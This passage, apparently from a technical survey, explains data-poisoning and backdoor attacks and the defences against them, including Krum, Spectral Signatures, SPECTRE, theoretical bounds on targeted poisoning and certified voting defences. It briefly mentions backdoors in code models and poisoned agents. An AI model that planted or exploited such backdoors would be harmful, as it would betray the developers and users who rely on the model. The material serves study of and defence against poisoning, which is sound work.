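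The results depended on what the attacker controlled. An attacker who could send the server any model, and who kept that model within a chosen distance of the current one, got past every defence. Krum could strengthen this attack, because it sometimes discarded the honest updates and kept the poisoned one. An attacker who could change only their own training data got past norm clipping and the geometric median but failed against Krum. This attacker also failed against Multi-Krum on images but got past it on tweets. Training on the poisoned data moved the attacker's model unusually far from the others, which made the update easy to reject.

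Ordinary data poisoning is closer to the second case, since the attacker supplies examples but does not control training. The experiments show that a geometric filter can block a backdoor in that case, even though no theorem about the filter covers backdoors. Wang and colleagues list this as a weakness of their attack and suggest that better-designed data might overcome it.

Krum also rejected updates from honest users, because it filtered out unusual updates whether or not they were malicious. In one experiment, ten honest users had correctly labelled pictures of the same airline's planes. Krum never accepted an update from any of them, and Multi-Krum did so only when several of them took part in the same round. In another experiment, an honest user had 588 correctly labelled pictures of a different airline's planes. Krum blocked the attacker but also rejected this user, so the final model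 was poor at recognising those planes.

The backdoor became less effective as honest users held more correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. A defence that rejects these honest users therefore also rejects the data that would counteract the attack.

### Filters on learned representations

A network that has learned a backdoor has small gradients on the poisoned examples, but it still has to detect the trigger to give them the wrong label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the trigger in the network's learned representation, the vector of activations that an input produces in a later layer. They expect training to amplify the trigger there because the trigger alone predicts the attacker's label.

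They also tried the robust optimisation techniques that gradient filtering is based on, citing Sever among others, and found that these could not reliably detect the poisoned examples. They give no figures for this test, but the result is direct evidence that filters with a guarantee for the average loss can miss backdoors.

Their own method, usually called Spectral Signatures, resembles Sever with representations in place of gradients:

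1. Train the network on the whole dataset.
2. For each label, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every training example with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Score each example as Sever does, by its squared projection onto the direction v of greatest variance.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. Their number is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

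Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart. Let Δ be the difference between their means, and let both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction. If poison makes up a share ε of the examples with one label, the condition is

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The means must be at least 7.7σ apart at ε = 10% and at least 24.5σ apart at ε = 1%. This minimum distance scales as 1/√ε, as in the calculation of how far out poison can be without Sever detecting it.

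In the proof, mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. When this term is large compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance, v, must be close to the direction of Δ, and the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of either group lies further than σ/√ε from its own mean along v. A cut halfway between the means therefore misplaces at most about a share ε of each group. The lemma assumes this separation and does not prove that training will produce it.

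The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, and triggers consisting of a single pixel or a small shape. The attacker added mislabelled images equal to 5% or 10% of one label's images, which is about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. These are some of the results:

| Target label | Poisoned images | Backdoor success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Same error in a clean network |
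|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The filter missed the most poison where the backdoor was weakest. In the main results, it removed every poisoned image whenever the backdoor had worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. This fits the idea that the representation carries a strong signal only after the network has learned the trigger well. The 57 poisoned images the filter missed in the first row were too few to reinstall the backdoor.

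Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%, although the method discards many genuine images. With an upper bound of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are genuine.

The filter also worked with less separation between clean and poisoned data than its lemma requires. For two of the backdoors, Tran and colleagues report how far the poison moved the mean representation and how widely the clean representations spread. If the attacker added 500 images to 5,000, these figures put the clean and poisoned means no more than about four to six standard deviations apart, measured in the direction of greatest spread. The lemma requires about eight.

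The filter might work less well when a label covers very different kinds of input, because this raises the variance of the clean representations. The researchers merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The filter still removed every poisoned image. When they instead added poisoned pets to the car label, at most six poisoned images remained.

### Attacks that leave little separation

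The standard attacks in these experiments use mislabelled images with a visible trigger, which makes the network likely to represent them differently from clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures against an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training images. The target class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers specified this class for the defence to examine. The defence flagged 135 images per test. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, and in the best case they included almost half of the poisoned images. The researchers attribute this to the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images of the target class.

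Detection can also fail when the poisoned and clean groups differ only in a direction where the clean data vary little. This is why the filter missed the backdoor in the previous section's linear regression, even though the poison raised the variance along the trigger a hundredfold.

Whitening solves this problem by rescaling the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. In the regression example, the variance along the trigger would then be about 100 and would stand out. However, the defender has to estimate the clean variance from poisoned data. The ordinary sample variance would not work because it includes the poison, so dividing by it would make the variance exactly 1 in the trigger direction too.

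Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) address this problem for learned representations in *SPECTRE* by estimating the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics before whitening. They report that their method completely removed the backdoor whenever a benchmark attack succeeded, including in cases where earlier methods could not detect the poison.

Later tests on other attacks were less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied SPECTRE to distilled datasets, which are small synthetic training sets meant to replace much larger ones. The researchers examined only the class that contained the poison. In one of the cases they describe, SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples on SVHN, a set of house-number images. It failed to separate them on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset. The researchers conclude that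 SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against their attack.

Detection is also still a problem outside image recognition. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested on models of program code succeeded 100% of the time, even when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The poisoned models performed well enough on ordinary tasks that a developer might have preferred them to the clean ones.

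*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses two models. The main model trains continually on data from all users. In each round, a second "shadow" model trains from scratch on data from the users that a filter classifies as benign, and its training stops early. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with SPECTRE as the filter, this procedure prevents the shadow model from learning the backdoor. The evidence from Wang and colleagues in 2020 therefore does not rule out every defence based on robust statistics. Early stopping is also consistent with the measurements by Hong and colleagues, since it can end training before the model has fully learned any poison the filter missed.

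### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

All of these filters assume something about how poisoned data differ from clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without information about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features, so no method can detect them in general.

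Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 messages in a spam filter's training set look like advertising, end with the same unusual sentence and are labeled "good mail". An attacker may have written them to install a backdoor, or they may come from a newsletter that employees signed up for and that always ends with that sentence. If they come from a newsletter, the sentence is a useful feature that the spam filter should learn.

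The training set can be identical in both cases. Any procedure that uses only this set must treat the messages the same way in both, so it either keeps a backdoor in the first case or deletes genuine mail in the second. More computing power does not help, because the data do not contain the information needed to tell the cases apart. A developer could get that information from outside the training set by asking the employees about the labels.

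Krum's treatment of the honest users with aeroplane pictures is a practical example of the second error. The difficulty here is that the developer does not know which labelling is correct. The NP-hardness result of Wang and colleagues instead concerns the computing time needed to find a deviation from a known correct labelling.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They formalize this assumption and use it to derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees, which they report is also effective in practice. The assumption is plausible for many attacks, because a model must respond strongly to a trigger for it to override everything else in the input. It could fail if the backdoor is weaker or the dataset contains a stronger natural feature.

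The other methods rely on similar assumptions. Spectral Signatures needs the poisoned representations to be far from the clean ones, and SPECTRE needs a good estimate of the clean covariance. Sever assumes only that genuine gradients have limited variance. This is enough to bound the clean gradient, but not to tell whether a small group of examples with modest gradients is a backdoor or genuine data, such as a newsletter.

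### Filtering and learning without the backdoor

Manoj and Blum show that, under certain conditions, finding the poisoned examples (backdoor filtering) is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that is usually right on new inputs, both with and without the attacker's patch (robust generalisation). Under those conditions, a developer who tries to train a model to ignore triggers without first finding the poisoned examples faces nearly the same difficulty.

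Their setting makes several assumptions:

- The poisoned examples are ordinary inputs with a patch and a false label, and the patch does not change the true label.
- The developer knows the family of patches that the attacker might use, though not which one, and can train against all of them.
- The class of classifiers contains the true labelling rule.
- There are enough genuine examples for robust performance on them to carry over to new inputs.

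Suppose a robust classifier is wrong on 1% of genuine messages, counting a message as wrong if any permitted patch causes an error. The developer runs the classifier on the training set and removes every example whose given label differs from its prediction. This removes at most about 1% of the genuine examples. A poisoned example has a false label, so the developer removes it whenever the classifier labels the patched message correctly. If half of all mail is spam, the classifier is wrong on at most 2% of spam, so this filter removes at least about 98% of the poison if the attacker patched randomly chosen spam.

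For the other direction, suppose a filter has discarded a share κ of the genuine examples and left a set in which a share ρ is poisoned. The developer then looks for the classifier with the smallest robust error on this set, meaning the error under the worst permitted patch for each example. The true rule classifies every genuine example correctly, patched or not, so its robust error on the set is at most ρ, and the best classifier's is no higher. Even if the best classifier fails on every genuine example that the filter discarded, it is wrong on a share of at most about ρ + κ of the original genuine examples. With enough data, roughly the same bound holds for new inputs.

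The second argument also depends heavily on its assumptions. Under them, training against every permitted patch limits the robust error to about ε even without a filter, because κ is then zero and ρ equals ε. At 1% poison the limit would be about 1%, a far stronger result than any bound on the clean loss. Filtering is needed to push the error well below the share of poison.

In practice, the developer rarely knows the family of patches. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned responded to file paths that were not in the poisoned data, and the edge-case backdoors used no patch. Even for a known family, finding the classifier with the smallest robust error can be computationally hard, especially for a neural network. The equivalence implies that these obstacles affect both training a backdoor-free model and finding the poisoned examples. If a developer could reliably train backdoor-free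 models under these conditions, they could also find most of the poisoned examples by comparing the model's predictions with the training labels.

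## Guarantees for individual predictions and the best achievable error

A developer who may not find the poisoned examples can still seek a guarantee about the predictions of a model trained on data that contains them. These guarantees differ in what they assume the attacker knows when corrupting the training set, and in whether they cover an average over inputs or a single input.

### Four guarantees

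Let S be a clean training set of n examples from the distribution D, and let B(S) be the collection of all training sets that differ from S in at most εn examples. A learner A turns a training set S′ into a classifier, and A(S′)(x) is that classifier's prediction on input x.

1. Bounded average error. After the worst corruption, the classifier errs on at most a share α of clean inputs:

   E[ max over S′ in B(S) of Pr(A(S′)(x) ≠ y) ] ≤ α

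   The expectation is over S, and the probability is over a test example (x, y) from D.

2. Bounded adversarial risk. The attacker sees the test example before corrupting the training set, and can still cause an error on at most a share α of test examples:

   Pr( A(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ in B(S) ) ≤ α

   Here the probability is over both S and (x, y).

3. A pointwise certificate. For the training set S′ that the developer received and one given input x, no permitted corruption changes the prediction:

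   A(S″)(x) = A(S′)(x) for every S″ in B(S′)

   The unknown clean set S is one of these S″, so the prediction is the one that clean training would have given.

4. A certificate that also covers triggers. Let T(x) contain x and every input that the attacker could turn it into at test time. Then:

   A(S″)(x′) = A(S′)(x) for every S″ in B(S′) and every x′ in T(x)

The average error and the adversarial risk both combine an average over test inputs with a maximum over the attacker's corruptions, but in a different order. For the average error, the attacker must choose one corrupted training set before the random test input is drawn. For the adversarial risk, the input is drawn first, and the attacker can choose a different corruption for each one. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of an average, so an upper bound on the adversarial risk also bounds the average error, but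 an upper bound on the average error need not bound the adversarial risk.

Adversarial risk is still an average over inputs. If it is 2%, the forged invoice may be among that 2%, and the developer does not learn which inputs are. Like the clean loss, adversarial risk does not measure errors on marked spam if clean mail never contains the mark. Only a certificate can guarantee the prediction for a particular message.

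A pointwise certificate for a spam message does not cover the same message with a mark added. The developer could compute a new certificate when the marked message arrives, but it would show only that the poison has not changed the prediction for that message. A clean model might also have let the marked message through, as Roychoudhury and Veldanda's clean filter sometimes did. To rule that out, the developer needs a certificate that also covers changes to the test input.

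### Twenty rare inputs

A small example shows how far average error and adversarial risk can differ. Suppose a company receives twenty newsletters whose text never changes, and each makes up 0.95% of the company's mail. Some are spam and some are not, and knowing one newsletter's label doesn't help predict another's. The training set has a million messages, including about 9,500 copies of each newsletter. The filter gives each newsletter the label that most of its training copies have and classifies all other mail correctly.

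An attacker who controls 1% of the training set can replace 10,000 messages. If they do not know which message will matter, they can replace every copy of one newsletter with mislabelled copies. They can also split the replacements between two newsletters, since replacing just over half of the copies of each is enough to outvote the genuine labels. This raises the error rate to 1.9%, and no other choice of 10,000 replacements does more damage to this filter.

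An attacker who knows the test message can use the whole budget on it, which is enough to reverse the classifier's label for any one of the twenty newsletters. The adversarial risk is therefore 19%, although no single corrupted training set causes an error rate above 1.9%.

A better learning algorithm would not help much, because the attacker can give all copies of the tested newsletter either label, leaving no evidence of the true label in the training set. If the true labels were decided by coin tosses, every algorithm would misclassify the tested newsletter at least half the time.

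### Poison with correct labels

The gap can be wider still, even if the attacker never uses a false label. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who can add any number of training examples but must label them correctly. In one case they consider, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels one interval positive and everything else negative. The true label is negative everywhere, and the learner returns the longest positive interval that fits the training data.

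With 1,000 clean examples drawn uniformly at random, the longest gap between neighbouring examples covers about 0.75% of the inputs on average, and the learner mislabels only the inputs in that gap. To attack a chosen input, the attacker adds correctly labelled negative examples to all the other gaps until the one around the target is the longest, and the learner then labels the target positive. This works for every input that is not in the training set, so the adversarial risk is 100%. The average error never rises, because extra examples cannot lengthen the longest gap.

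A learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the positive examples fits every such training set equally well. When there are no positive examples, it labels everything negative, so the attack has no effect. Two learners with similar guarantees for the average error can therefore behave completely differently on chosen inputs.

### A vanishing or a constant share of poison

The first general results on adversarial risk depend on whether the share of poison shrinks as the dataset grows. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, and that the number b of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset size n, for example as √n. They prove that any class learnable from clean data is then also learnable under targeted poisoning, with an adversarial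 risk as close to zero as the developer likes.

If b of the n training examples are poisoned, their simplest method trains on a random sample of √(n/b) examples. The chance that this sample contains any poison is at most √(b/n). With a trillion examples and a million poisoned ones, the sample has 1,000 examples and at least a 99.9% chance of being clean. The method leaves nearly all the data unused, and it works only if the attacker cannot predict the random choice. Another of their methods uses voting, which does not need this condition and also provides certificates.

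The paper proves that, for linear classifiers in three dimensions, the result reverses if the attacker controls a constant share of the data, however small. The clean inputs lie on two parallel circles, one above the origin with positive labels and one below it with negative labels. To attack an input on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels in a short arc around it and in the opposite arc on the lower circle. A tilted plane then perfectly separates the positive and negative labels in the altered data.

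The altered training set looks exactly like clean data labeled by the tilted plane. A learner that would label the target correctly if the tilted plane were the true rule must therefore mislabel it under the actual rule. Since every point on the circles can be the target, the adversarial risk approaches 100% for every learner whose error on clean data falls to zero as the dataset grows.

### The best rate when a perfect classifier exists

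*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) again assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect on clean data. It shows that the smallest achievable adversarial risk for a given share ε is Θ(dε), which means that it is proportional to dε up to constant factors. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with m features and an adjustable threshold have a VC dimension of m + 1.

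The upper bound comes from dividing the training set into about 7εn parts, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote. The attacker can poison at most εn parts, or roughly one in seven. Each part contains about 1/(7ε) examples, and a suitable learner with that many clean examples has an expected error of at most 7dε. The attacker can win the vote on an input only if at least a sixth of the classifiers would get it wrong even without poison. By Markov's inequality, this happens on at most a fraction 6 × 7dε = 42dε of test inputs.

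The lower bound uses a distribution much like the one with the newsletters. It has d − 1 rare inputs, each with probability ε/2, and one common input with the remaining probability. The true labels are random. A test input is rare with probability ε(d − 1)/2, and in at least half of these cases it occurs at most εn times in the training set. The attacker can then relabel all its copies, and the learner can do no better than guess. For any class with at least three classifiers, the resulting bound is the smaller of dε/32 and 1%.

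The constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01%, the best achievable risk in the worst case lies between 0.003% and 4.2%. Hanneke and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and they list closing the gap as an open problem.

This upper bound applies to linear classifiers in three dimensions, which have a small VC dimension, but it does not contradict the result with the two circles. The attack on the circles needs a learner accurate enough to follow the labels in an arc that holds less than a share ε of the data. The voting method trains each classifier on about 1/(7ε) examples however large the dataset is, so its error on clean data need not fall to zero. A learner that ignores such fine detail loses some accuracy, but it also prevents an attacker with a share ε from exploiting that detail.

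The choice of learner matters a great deal. Blum and colleagues construct data with a clear margin on which support vector machines are vulnerable to a single, correctly labelled poisoned example. For 5,116 features, the number in the Enron experiment, keeping the adversarial risk to 5% on these data would require at least 6 × 10¹⁵ clean examples. Their voting method can withstand t added examples with a training set of order dt/α, up to a logarithmic factor, where α is the permitted risk. For t = 1 this is about 100,000 examples, omitting the constant and the logarithm. Solving for α gives dt/n, the same rate as dε.

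### Guessing a poisoned coin

Real data rarely allow a perfect classifier. The goal then is a small excess error, which is the adversarial risk minus the clean error OPT of the best classifier in the class. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. This is much larger than dε when dε is small:

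| VC dimension d | Share of poison ε | dε (perfect classifier exists) | √(dε) (no perfect classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 5,116 | 0.01% | 51% | 72% |

These figures omit the constants. With them, the proven upper bound on the excess error is 36√(dε) · log(e/(dε)), which is below 100% only if dε is less than about 0.000004.

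The square root appears even when there is only one input and its label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p. The learner sees n earlier tosses and predicts the next one, while the attacker knows the next toss and can change εn of the earlier ones. Without an attack, a learner who knew p would be wrong with probability OPT = min(p, 1 − p).

Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after training on clean tosses of a coin with bias p. Suppose that its excess error without poison is at most √ε, since otherwise the lower bound already holds. The argument then runs as follows:

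1. At p = ½ + 2√ε, a prediction of 0 is wrong more often than a prediction of 1, by 4√ε. The learner can therefore predict 0 at most a quarter of the time, so F is at least ¾. By symmetry, F is at most ¼ at p = ½ − 2√ε.
2. Between these two points, which are 4√ε apart, F rises by at least ½. If the interval consists of 2/√ε steps of length 2ε, F must rise by at least √ε/4 within one of them.
3. The attacker picks the midpoint p* of that step as the coin's true bias. If the next toss is 0, they change about εn tosses so that the training set looks like one with bias p* + ε. If it is 1, they make it look like one with bias p* − ε.
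4. The learner cannot tell these training sets from clean ones, and each shifts its prediction towards the wrong answer. The excess error is therefore at least of order √ε.

A learner whose predictions change slowly with p gives the attacker less to exploit, but it also makes more mistakes on clean data when p is near one half. The rate √ε best balances these two effects.

The factor d arises because each of the d coins accounts for 1/d of the training data. An attacker who knows which coin will be tested can use the whole budget on it and corrupt a share dε of its tosses. The twenty newsletters were vulnerable to the same kind of concentrated attack. In the proof, Chornomaz and colleagues draw each coin's bias at random so that the learner cannot infer anything about one coin from the others.

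More data does not remove this error. For every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many dataset sizes.

### Why the learner has to use randomness

A deterministic learner does far worse in the coin problem. Suppose it predicts whichever result was more common in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the attacker can change 100 of them. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so the attacker can reverse the majority about 95% of the time. The prediction would be wrong half the time without an attack, and the attacker can reverse about 95% of the correct predictions. The learner is therefore wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

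Now suppose the learner draws a random sample of 100 tosses and predicts the majority. The attack lowers the expected number of tosses that show the right answer from 50 to 49, a fifth of a standard deviation. The learner is then wrong about 58% of the time, so its excess error is 8 percentage points, close to √ε = 10%.

Chornomaz and colleagues generalise this idea to other classes. For a finite class of m classifiers, their learner picks each one with probability proportional to the weight e^(−t · training error), where t = √(log m / ε). With 1,000 classifiers and ε = 0.01%, t is about 263. A classifier whose training error is one percentage point higher than another's is only 7% as likely to be picked, so the learner still favours accurate classifiers. The poison can change any training error by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes each weight by less than 3%. For an infinite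 class, the learner first uses a small random sample of the data to reduce the class to a finite set of representative classifiers.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers. The learner can draw a threshold r between 0 and 1 and predict 1 if its probability of predicting 1 is at least r. In the coin example, the attack lowers the probability of the right answer from 50% to 42%, so it changes the prediction only if r falls between these values. The attacker can see r but cannot change it, and the coin's bias was already fixed when the learner drew r.

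Hanneke and colleagues prove in their main theorem that an attacker can force a deterministic learner to have an error of at least about 2 · OPT, while Chornomaz and colleagues cite the same work for an error close to 1. Both statements follow from one proof. If a deterministic learner's prediction changes from 0 to 1 as p increases, there is some bias q at which it predicts each result half the time. At that bias, changing slightly more than √n tosses is almost always enough to produce either prediction, so the attacker can force an error of nearly 1. Since OPT is at most one half, an error of nearly 1 is at least about twice OPT. The two figures coincide when q is near one half, as it is for the majority rule.

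This weakness affects only inputs whose labels are close to the threshold at which the learner's prediction changes. If the coin showed heads 60% of the time, the attacker would have to change about 1,000 of the 10,000 tosses to reverse the majority. A deterministic filter can therefore be safe on messages whose labels are clear, but no theorem for arbitrary distributions can guarantee that most messages have clear labels.

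### Stable predictions and correct ones

A pointwise certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. A spam filter that lets every message through, whatever its training data, would get a perfect certificate for each one. Hanneke and colleagues therefore split adversarial risk into two parts, the clean error and the share of inputs on which an attacker can change the prediction. With two labels, the adversarial risk is at least the larger of the two parts and at most their sum. If a filter has a clean error of 3% and an attacker can change its prediction on 5% of messages, its adversarial risk is between 5% and 8%.

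Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, certify that individual predictions are correct. For each input, their learner outputs a label and a corruption limit, expressed as a share of the training data. The label is correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that share and the true rule belongs to the class of classifiers under consideration.

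The learner labels an invoice by comparing two classifiers. One has the fewest training errors among all those that block the invoice, and the other has the fewest among all those that let it through. Suppose the first makes 40 errors on 10,000 training messages and the second makes 300. If the true rule let the invoice through, at least 300 training messages would contradict it. Only the attacker's messages can contradict the true rule, so the invoice must be spam unless the attacker controls at least 300 messages. The learner therefore outputs "spam" with a level of 2.99%, or 299 of the 10,000 messages.

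Finding these classifiers can be hard. For linear classifiers, computing the larger of the two error counts amounts to solving the NP-complete problem that Gupta and colleagues studied.

No learner with this kind of guarantee can certify more inputs. Balcan and colleagues prove that an input is safe against every attack that corrupts a share ε of the training set exactly when all classifiers that differ from the true rule on at most a share 2ε of the clean training set agree on it. Suppose a classifier h′ disagrees with the true rule on the input and on 2% of the training examples. An attacker who can corrupt 1% of the training set can relabel half of those examples to match h′. The same training set could have arisen if h′ were the true rule and the attacker had relabelled the other half. A learner that is confident about the input would be wrong in one of these two cases.

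The share of inputs that pass this test depends on the data. For linear classifiers and inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the share that fail is at most about 2π√d · ε. With nine dimensions, 1% poison and enough data, the learner can certify more than 80% of inputs. With 5,116 dimensions, the same bound guarantees 80% only if ε is below about 0.04%. The bound is still far better than the worst-case rate, because it grows with √d instead of d.

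The same paper connects a guarantee for the average error to guarantees for individual predictions. It considers linear classifiers on data from a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, with an attacker who cannot choose which training examples to replace. An existing algorithm that gives outliers less weight finds a classifier h whose average error is at most a constant times ε. The true rule must then be one of the linear classifiers that disagree with h on no more than this share of inputs. If all of these classifiers agree on an input, their answer is correct. Balcan and colleagues turn this into a polynomial-time algorithm. As with strongly convex losses, the average guarantee protects individual inputs here because classifiers that are close on average also agree on most inputs, and the developer can check which ones.

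### What the rates mean for large models

The guarantee of correctness becomes useless for very flexible models. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that if two classifiers fit the training set perfectly but disagree on an input, the learner has to abstain on that input. If a class of neural networks can fit the training set and still give any label to a new image, the learner would have to abstain on every new image. Blum and Saless propose a modified definition that uses regularisation to give useful guarantees in such cases.

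The rate dε has a similar problem. If a network can fit every possible labelling of its n training inputs, its VC dimension d is at least n. Poisoning even one example makes ε at least 1/n, so dε is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

Adding training data does not improve the bound if the model grows in proportion. With t poisoned examples, dε equals t · d/n, which depends only on t when d/n is fixed. This resembles the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, but it cannot explain why that number also held for models of a fixed size, and the bound does not cover triggers.

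These rates describe the worst distribution for a given class, so they do not prove that large models are vulnerable on ordinary data. In these worst-case distributions, a learner cannot use what it knows about one rare input to predict another. Real images and emails share features, so genuine examples of one message can protect the prediction on another. A formula in d and ε alone also cannot capture the differences between targets that Xu and colleagues measured. A useful guarantee for a large model must use something more specific than its VC dimension, such as a margin, the shape of the data or how the trained model behaves on the particular input.

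## Certificates from voting and from added noise

Training many models on different parts of the data and letting them vote, as in the previous section, can also give pointwise certificates. If an attacker can influence only a few models and the vote on an input is won by a wide enough margin, the attacker can't change the prediction for that input.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a voting method that works with neural networks. It has three steps:

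1. Compute a number from each training example with a fixed function, called a hash, and divide it by k. The remainder decides which of k parts the example joins. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give the new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one example inserted near the start would push every later example into a different part and could affect every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

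Under these rules, inserting or deleting an example changes one part, and so at most one vote. An attacker who knows the hash can steer each poisoned example into a chosen part. The certificate still holds, because it is calculated for the worst case, in which every poisoned example changes a different vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 140 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and the rest spread over other classes. The most damaging single change turns a cat vote into a dog vote, which reduces the gap from 80 to 78. After 40 such changes the vote is tied at 100 each. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the prediction survives any 40 changes if that class is "cat", but only 39 if it is "dog".

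In general, if the winning class c has n_c votes, the prediction is safe against

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

changes. The maximum is over all other classes c′, t_c′ is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The new example may fall into a different part from the old one, which changes two models. A certificate for 40 changes therefore covers 20 replacements. In a training set of 50,000 examples, that is ε = 0.04% in the contamination model.

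The proof assumes nothing about the loss, the gradients or the data distribution, and it holds for any model that the developer can train deterministically.

### What the votes reveal about a trigger

Suppose 250 spam filters, each trained on a different part of the mail, vote on an ordinary spam message. If 220 vote "spam" and 30 vote "good mail", the prediction is safe against 94 changes to the training mail. Like any pointwise certificate, this one covers only the message that was voted on, so a copy with the attacker's mark added needs a separate vote.

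Suppose the marked copy gets 130 votes for "good mail" and 120 for "spam", so the certificate covers only five changes. If the attacker could have made 20, poison may have decided the result, so the developer has a reason to check the message by hand.

If the marked copy instead gets 200 votes for "good mail", the certificate covers 75 changes. Twenty changes can affect at most 20 of those votes, so at least 180 came from filters the poison did not touch. The message is still spam, and the filters let it through because they treat the mark itself as a sign of ordinary mail, not because of the poison.

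*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2023) states that voting defends against backdoors if adding the trigger to a test input would not fool models trained without poisoned data. In that case, m insertions can put a backdoor in at most m models, whatever the trigger looks like and however many triggers the attacker uses.

### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly by the vote and have a certificate for a given number of changes. Levine and Feizi allow the attacker to spend the whole budget of changes on each test input separately. One minus the certified accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the adversarial risk at that budget.

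The table gives some of their results. The last column is the largest number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
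| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A vote of k models can certify at most k/2 changes, so larger certificates require more models. But each model then has less data and makes more mistakes. Handwritten digits are easy enough that the vote is still usable with 20 images per model. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 models is wrong more often than right, and even a vote of 50 is only 70% accurate, compared with the 92% to 93% that Tran and colleagues reported for ordinary networks. Part of that gap may come from the different type of network.

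Training takes little compute because each model uses so little data. Each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about a minute and a half to train on a single graphics processor. At prediction time, however, every input has to go through all 50 models.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 89% and certified half of the test images against 392 label changes. The certificate does not cover poisoned images, because one altered image could change the shared features and affect every model.

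### Overlapping parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains larger certificates by putting each example in more than one training set. It splits the data into kd parts, sends each part to d of kd training sets, and trains one model on each set. Each model still sees about 1/k of the data, and one poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models.

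The gain comes from the way votes are split among the models that share a part. In the original method, the attacker can aim every poisoned example at a model that votes for the winner, so each example reduces the gap by two votes. With overlapping sets, a poisoned example reaches a fixed group of d models, and some of them may already vote for another class. Suppose d is 10, and in one group six models vote for the winner, two for the runner-up and two for other classes. Turning all ten towards the runner-up reduces the gap by 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 votes, while the original method would have to allow for 20. The certificate assumes that the attacker picks the groups where the damage is greatest.

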